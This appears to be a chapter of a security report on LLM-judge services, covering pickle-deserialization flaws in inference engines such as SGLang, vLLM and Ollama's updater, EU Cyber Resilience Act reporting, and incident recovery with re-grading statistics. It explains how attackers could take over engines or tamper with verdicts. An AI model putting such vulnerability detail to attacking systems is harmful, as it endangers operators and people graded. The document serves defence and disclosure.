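A large model often runs as several processes that exchange data, and many engines use the messaging library ZeroMQ for this. One of its Python functions, recv_pyobj(), receives a message and immediately unpacks it with pickle, which can run code contained in the message. If the connection is open to the network and requires no login, anyone who can reach it can take over the engine with one message.

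Researchers at Oligo Security found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in five other engines. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* traces the spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's engine reuses code from both. Oligo and The Hacker News reported the outcomes below in November 2025.

| Engine | CVE number | Outcome by November 2025 |
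|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Avoided by making a new version of the engine core the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in version 0.18.2, which checks each message with a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed by replacing pickle with msgpack, a binary data format |
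| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Unpatched |

The projects fixed the flaw to different degrees. The Hacker News reports that vLLM's developers didn't repair the old core, so an operator who switched back to it would be vulnerable again, although Oligo counts vLLM as fixed. NVIDIA's key blocks processes that don't have it, but if the receiver still uses pickle, a compromised process that holds the key can attack the others. Removing pickle, as Meta and Modular did, is the better repair because the new formats carry data without instructions.

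Users of the two engines without CVE numbers were the most exposed, because security scanners mostly compare installed packages with a list of CVE entries. A scanner looking for vLLM's entry would have found nothing on a machine running SGLang, although the same code was there. A bill of materials can miss the code too, because it usually lists packages and not files copied from elsewhere. A judge's operator should search the engine's source code for recv_pyobj() and pickle.loads(), which takes minutes.

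Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. It didn't report how many were vulnerable, and it sells a product that detects such attacks, so the number only roughly indicates the risk.

SGLang has had at least seven more flaws of this type in 2026. The US coordination centre CERT/CC published three in March, which SGLang's developers fixed in version 0.5.10. In May, it published two more, along with a flaw that let an attacker write files anywhere the server could. Cullen, who wrote the May notice, recorded that CERT/CC had contacted SGLang on 2 April and received no statement. No patch was available when the notice came out.

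Another flaw followed on 16 July, in a backup feature for models spread over many GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) again reported no patch and no response. It noted that the developers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default. The machine-readable part of the notice gave SGLang's status as "Unknown", so a program could not use that status to decide whether to block the engine.

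A flaw published on 30 July shows why partial repairs fail. SGLang had added a filter that refuses to unpack certain dangerous functions, but CERT/CC (2026) reports that an attacker could get past it because the list of forbidden functions was incomplete. The attacker would use the command that loads adapters, so even a judge that has no adapters could be attacked.

Following SGLang's own instructions could also expose a judge. Antiproof found that every serving example in the installation guide opened the server to all network connections. One of the flaws from May affected custom logit processors, small programs that adjust the probabilities of the next token. A judge's operator might well want such a processor to restrict the verdict to whole numbers from 1 to 10.

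An operator who stays with SGLang should turn off every feature the judge doesn't need, set SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to false, and let only the gateway reach the engine. CERT/CC recommends the setting and the network restriction until a patch arrives. If the judge must run on several machines connected by an untrusted network, a different engine is probably safer, though the operator would have to benchmark the judge again.

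### The Ollama updater

SGLang's maintainers were at least working on the underlying problem. On 27 January 2026, the security company Striga reported two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, and Ollama's developers hardly responded.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-42248, was in the updater's signature check, which reported success for every download. The Mac version checked signatures properly. The second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, let whoever controlled the update server choose where the updater saved the file. An attacker who controlled the update server, or redirected the computer to a false one, could combine the two flaws to place a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it would run at every login.

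Nobody replied from Ollama's security address, and one maintainer acknowledged the report and then stopped answering, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. After five weeks, Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, took over coordination. Its *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) made the flaws public on 29 April, 92 days after the first report and without a fix. It listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and said others might be. Striga checked the code of later releases and found both flaws still in 0.22.0.

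Publication seems to have prompted a repair after private contact had failed. Hartmann's *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* reports that a maintainer merged the repair on 11 May, twelve days after the advisory. The updater now accepts a file only if the signature is valid and the signer is Ollama's own company. A judge's operator should likewise check both the signature and the signer of model files.

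Operators could easily have missed the repair. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, which reproduces Ollama's release notes, lists it under version 0.23.3 as "harden update flows", with no CVE number or security warning. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, last modified on 17 June, still named no corrected version. Ollama had also fixed the loader flaw CVE-2026-7482 two months before the flaw received a CVE number, so scanners had nothing to match until then.

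Few judge services run on Windows desktops, but researchers grade answers on their own computers with Ollama. They should turn off automatic downloads and install updates by hand. In any case, a judge service shouldn't let its engine update itself, because each update changes the judge configuration without approval.

Ollama's developers were also silent about another flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an outsider crash the program. The initiative reported it in May 2025 and published it more than 13 months later as a zero-day, a flaw without a fix. When choosing an engine, an operator should consider how its developers handled earlier reports as well as how fast it runs.

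### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, now requires some vendors to report flaws to the authorities. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and include products already on the market, but most of the Act's rules apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

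The duties cover vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure is available, or within a month for a severe incident.

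Suppose the maker of a commercial inference engine learns at 10:00 on Monday that attackers are using a flaw in it. The early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the full notification by 10:00 on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of the company releasing a patch. The company sends all three through one EU platform to a national response team, which normally shares them with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours.

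These rules would probably not have forced Ollama to report its updater flaws, since neither Striga nor CERT Polska described any attacks that used them. TechTarget notes that a vulnerability patched before anyone exploits it is also exempt.

A hosted judge usually falls outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the Act covers software the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives, and that software a company runs remotely is regularly out of scope. However, CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* points out that a product includes its remote data processing, which the guide at cyberresilienceact.eu describes as remote components that the product needs to work. A company's own judge is therefore probably covered if the company sells a grading program that customers install and that sends every answer to the judge, but probably not if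 customers reach the judge only through a website.

The Commission's guidance on scope, published in July 2026, isn't binding, so an operator whose case is borderline needs legal advice. Open-source projects may come under lighter rules for "stewards", organisations that support free software without selling it. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, while the Commission refers more narrowly to manufacturers.

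An operator outside the Act can still have duties under other laws. If an attacker obtains applicants' answers, for example, the GDPR normally gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. Only a contract is likely to require the operator to report false verdicts, so customers should include that requirement in theirs.

### Gaps that have no CVE number

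CVE entries usually describe a flaw in a particular product that other people use. A missing safeguard in the product can qualify, as the empty signature check in Ollama did. But if a judge developer leaves the chat template out of a signed manifest, or an operator grades an answer twice and logs only the better score, there is no faulty product version to list and no standard process for reporting the problem.

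The finder should report such a gap to whoever can close it and include enough detail for someone else to confirm it.

| Gap | Who is likely to notice | Who should receive the report | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned chat template | Operator or auditor | Judge developer | Root digest of the release and name of the missing file |
| Unlogged rerun | Employee, or an auditor comparing KMS calls with records | Auditor first, then the operator | Request identifiers, times and the unexplained signatures |
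| Loader that accepts unsigned models | Operator | Developers of the serving platform | The settings and a test that reproduces the problem |
| Rubric edited without approval | Employee or auditor | Operator's management and the customer | Old and new digests, and the time of the change |

An embargo makes sense for an unsigned template, because an attacker could exploit the flaw before the developer signs a new manifest. The finder of an unlogged rerun should instead send the evidence to the auditor first, without an embargo, because secrecy benefits the operator and advance warning would give it time to invent an explanation.

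The operator should give each confirmed gap its own number and enter a notice in the verdict log, stating the affected dates and digests, who will close the gap and by when. Once witnesses have signed a checkpoint that covers the notice, the operator can't quietly withdraw it. If the operator ignores a report, the auditor can act as CERT Polska did for Ollama and publish the report after an agreed period.

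### Repairing a judge service

Suppose the example judge ran on an engine with a ShadowMQ flaw. A firewall change on day 12 let other tenants reach its message connection, and the operator discovered and blocked this access on day 40. At 10,000 verdicts a day, an attacker could have changed any of the 280,000 verdicts produced in those 28 days.

1. **Contain.** The operator disconnects the engine and stops issuing verdicts. It copies the machine's memory and disks before restarting anything, because a restart destroys evidence. The gateway can keep accepting and numbering answers for later.
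2. **Rotate keys.** The operator revokes every credential that the engine's machine could have read, and loads the replacements only into rebuilt machines. It also removes the old image's measurement from the policy for releasing the weight-decryption key, so that nobody can restart the flawed version with secret weights.
3. **Rebuild.** The operator builds new machines from signed files and a corrected engine, never from a backup of the compromised machine. It then benchmarks the judge again and signs a new manifest.
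4. **Find the affected verdicts.** The operator selects every record with the flawed configuration's digest and a time between day 12 and day 40.
5. **Re-grade.** The operator grades the stored answers again.
6. **Correct.** It adds a new log entry for each verdict that changes or that it can't confirm, and leaves the original in place.
7. **Notify.** It tells everyone who received or relied on an affected score.

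The digest matters in the fourth step because machines often receive a fix at different times. The period has to start when an attacker could first have used the flaw, not when someone published it. If the operator doesn't know that date, the period starts when the flawed image first ran. If the signing key may also have leaked, the operator has to date the records by witnessed checkpoints or outside timestamps.

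The operator can check all 280,000 verdicts for scores that someone changed after the judge wrote its output, without running the judge again. To do this, the operator confirms that the stored raw outputs match their digests and extracts the scores again with the recorded parser. Finding false output from a compromised engine requires a new grading.

Re-grading all 280,000 answers is feasible for the example judge. The earlier estimate was 0.35 seconds to read a 1,000-token answer, so the full set would take about 27 hours on the same GPUs. A judge that also writes out its reasoning would take several times as long.

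The corrected engine can change a few verdicts even without tampering, roughly 2,300 of the 280,000 at the 0.83% rate used earlier for a change of inference software. To find tampering, the operator should therefore first rerun the answers on the old engine. This should be done in an isolated environment, with no keys or network connection, because one of the stored answers may contain the original attack. The operator can then issue replacement scores from the corrected engine.

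A dishonest operator could use the repair as an excuse to re-grade everything and replace only the scores it dislikes. To prevent this, the operator should record its re-grading plan in the log before it starts, including which verdicts it will re-grade, how often, and when the new score replaces the old one. The same rule has to apply whether a score rises or falls.

Each correction should contain the original record's sequence number and digest, the new score or a digest of it, the new configuration, the reason and the incident number. If the answer has since been deleted, it can't be graded again, so the correction should mark the old verdict as unconfirmed.

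Corrections in the log don't reach a reader who saved the original verdict with its inclusion proof, because that proof stays valid forever. The operator should publish a signed and dated list of withdrawn sequence numbers. A payment system should check the latest list before it pays, as a browser checks for revoked certificates.

The operator should first notify customers who use the scores as rewards to train a model. A funding agency can reopen a decision and a leaderboard's maintainers can change a ranking, but a model trained on false rewards has already learned from them. Its developer would have to go back to a copy saved before day 12 and repeat the training, and every further day of training adds to the work they may have to discard.

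### Re-grading a sample

If grading all the answers again is too expensive, the operator can start with a random sample. When a share p of the verdicts is false and the operator re-grades n of them, the chance of finding at least one false verdict is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, the operator needs the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 verdicts are enough for a 95% chance, whether the judge issued 280,000 or a million. For p = 0.1%, the operator would need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives the approximate number.

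A sample of 299 verdicts with no false ones shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the 280,000 verdicts are false. That could still leave almost 2,800 false verdicts, which may be tolerable in data used to compare two models, but not for grants, where each false score harms someone.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker chose verdicts at random, which few attackers would do. A graded party wants to raise its own scores. If it altered 20 of the 280,000 verdicts, a sample of 299 would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the operator would need to re-grade about 39,000 verdicts, or 266,000 if only one had been altered.

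The operator should therefore choose most of the sample by motive and opportunity. It should re-grade every verdict that decided a payment or a release, every score just above a pass mark, and everything from a party that could have reached the engine. Re-grading 4,000 such verdicts at 0.35 seconds each takes less than half an hour. This selection will catch more targeted fraud than a random sample of the same size. The operator can then check a smaller random sample of the remaining verdicts for unexpected damage.

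Even an honest judge can give a different result when rerun. If this happens 0.83% of the time, 299 reruns will produce about 2.5 mismatches on average, with a 92% chance of at least one, so a single mismatch does not prove that a verdict was false. If 1% of the verdicts were also false, the expected number of mismatches would rise to about 5.5.

To keep false alarms below 5%, the operator would have to ignore fewer than six mismatches. The chance of detecting the tampering would then fall from 95% to about 46%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 1,400 reruns instead of 299.

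The operator can reduce this number by rerunning each mismatch a few times and checking its recorded output as described earlier. Rounding differences mostly flip close decisions, but an attacker changing an outcome may need to move a score by several points. If every rerun differs from the recorded score by that much, the operator should treat the verdict as false even if the total number of mismatches looks normal.
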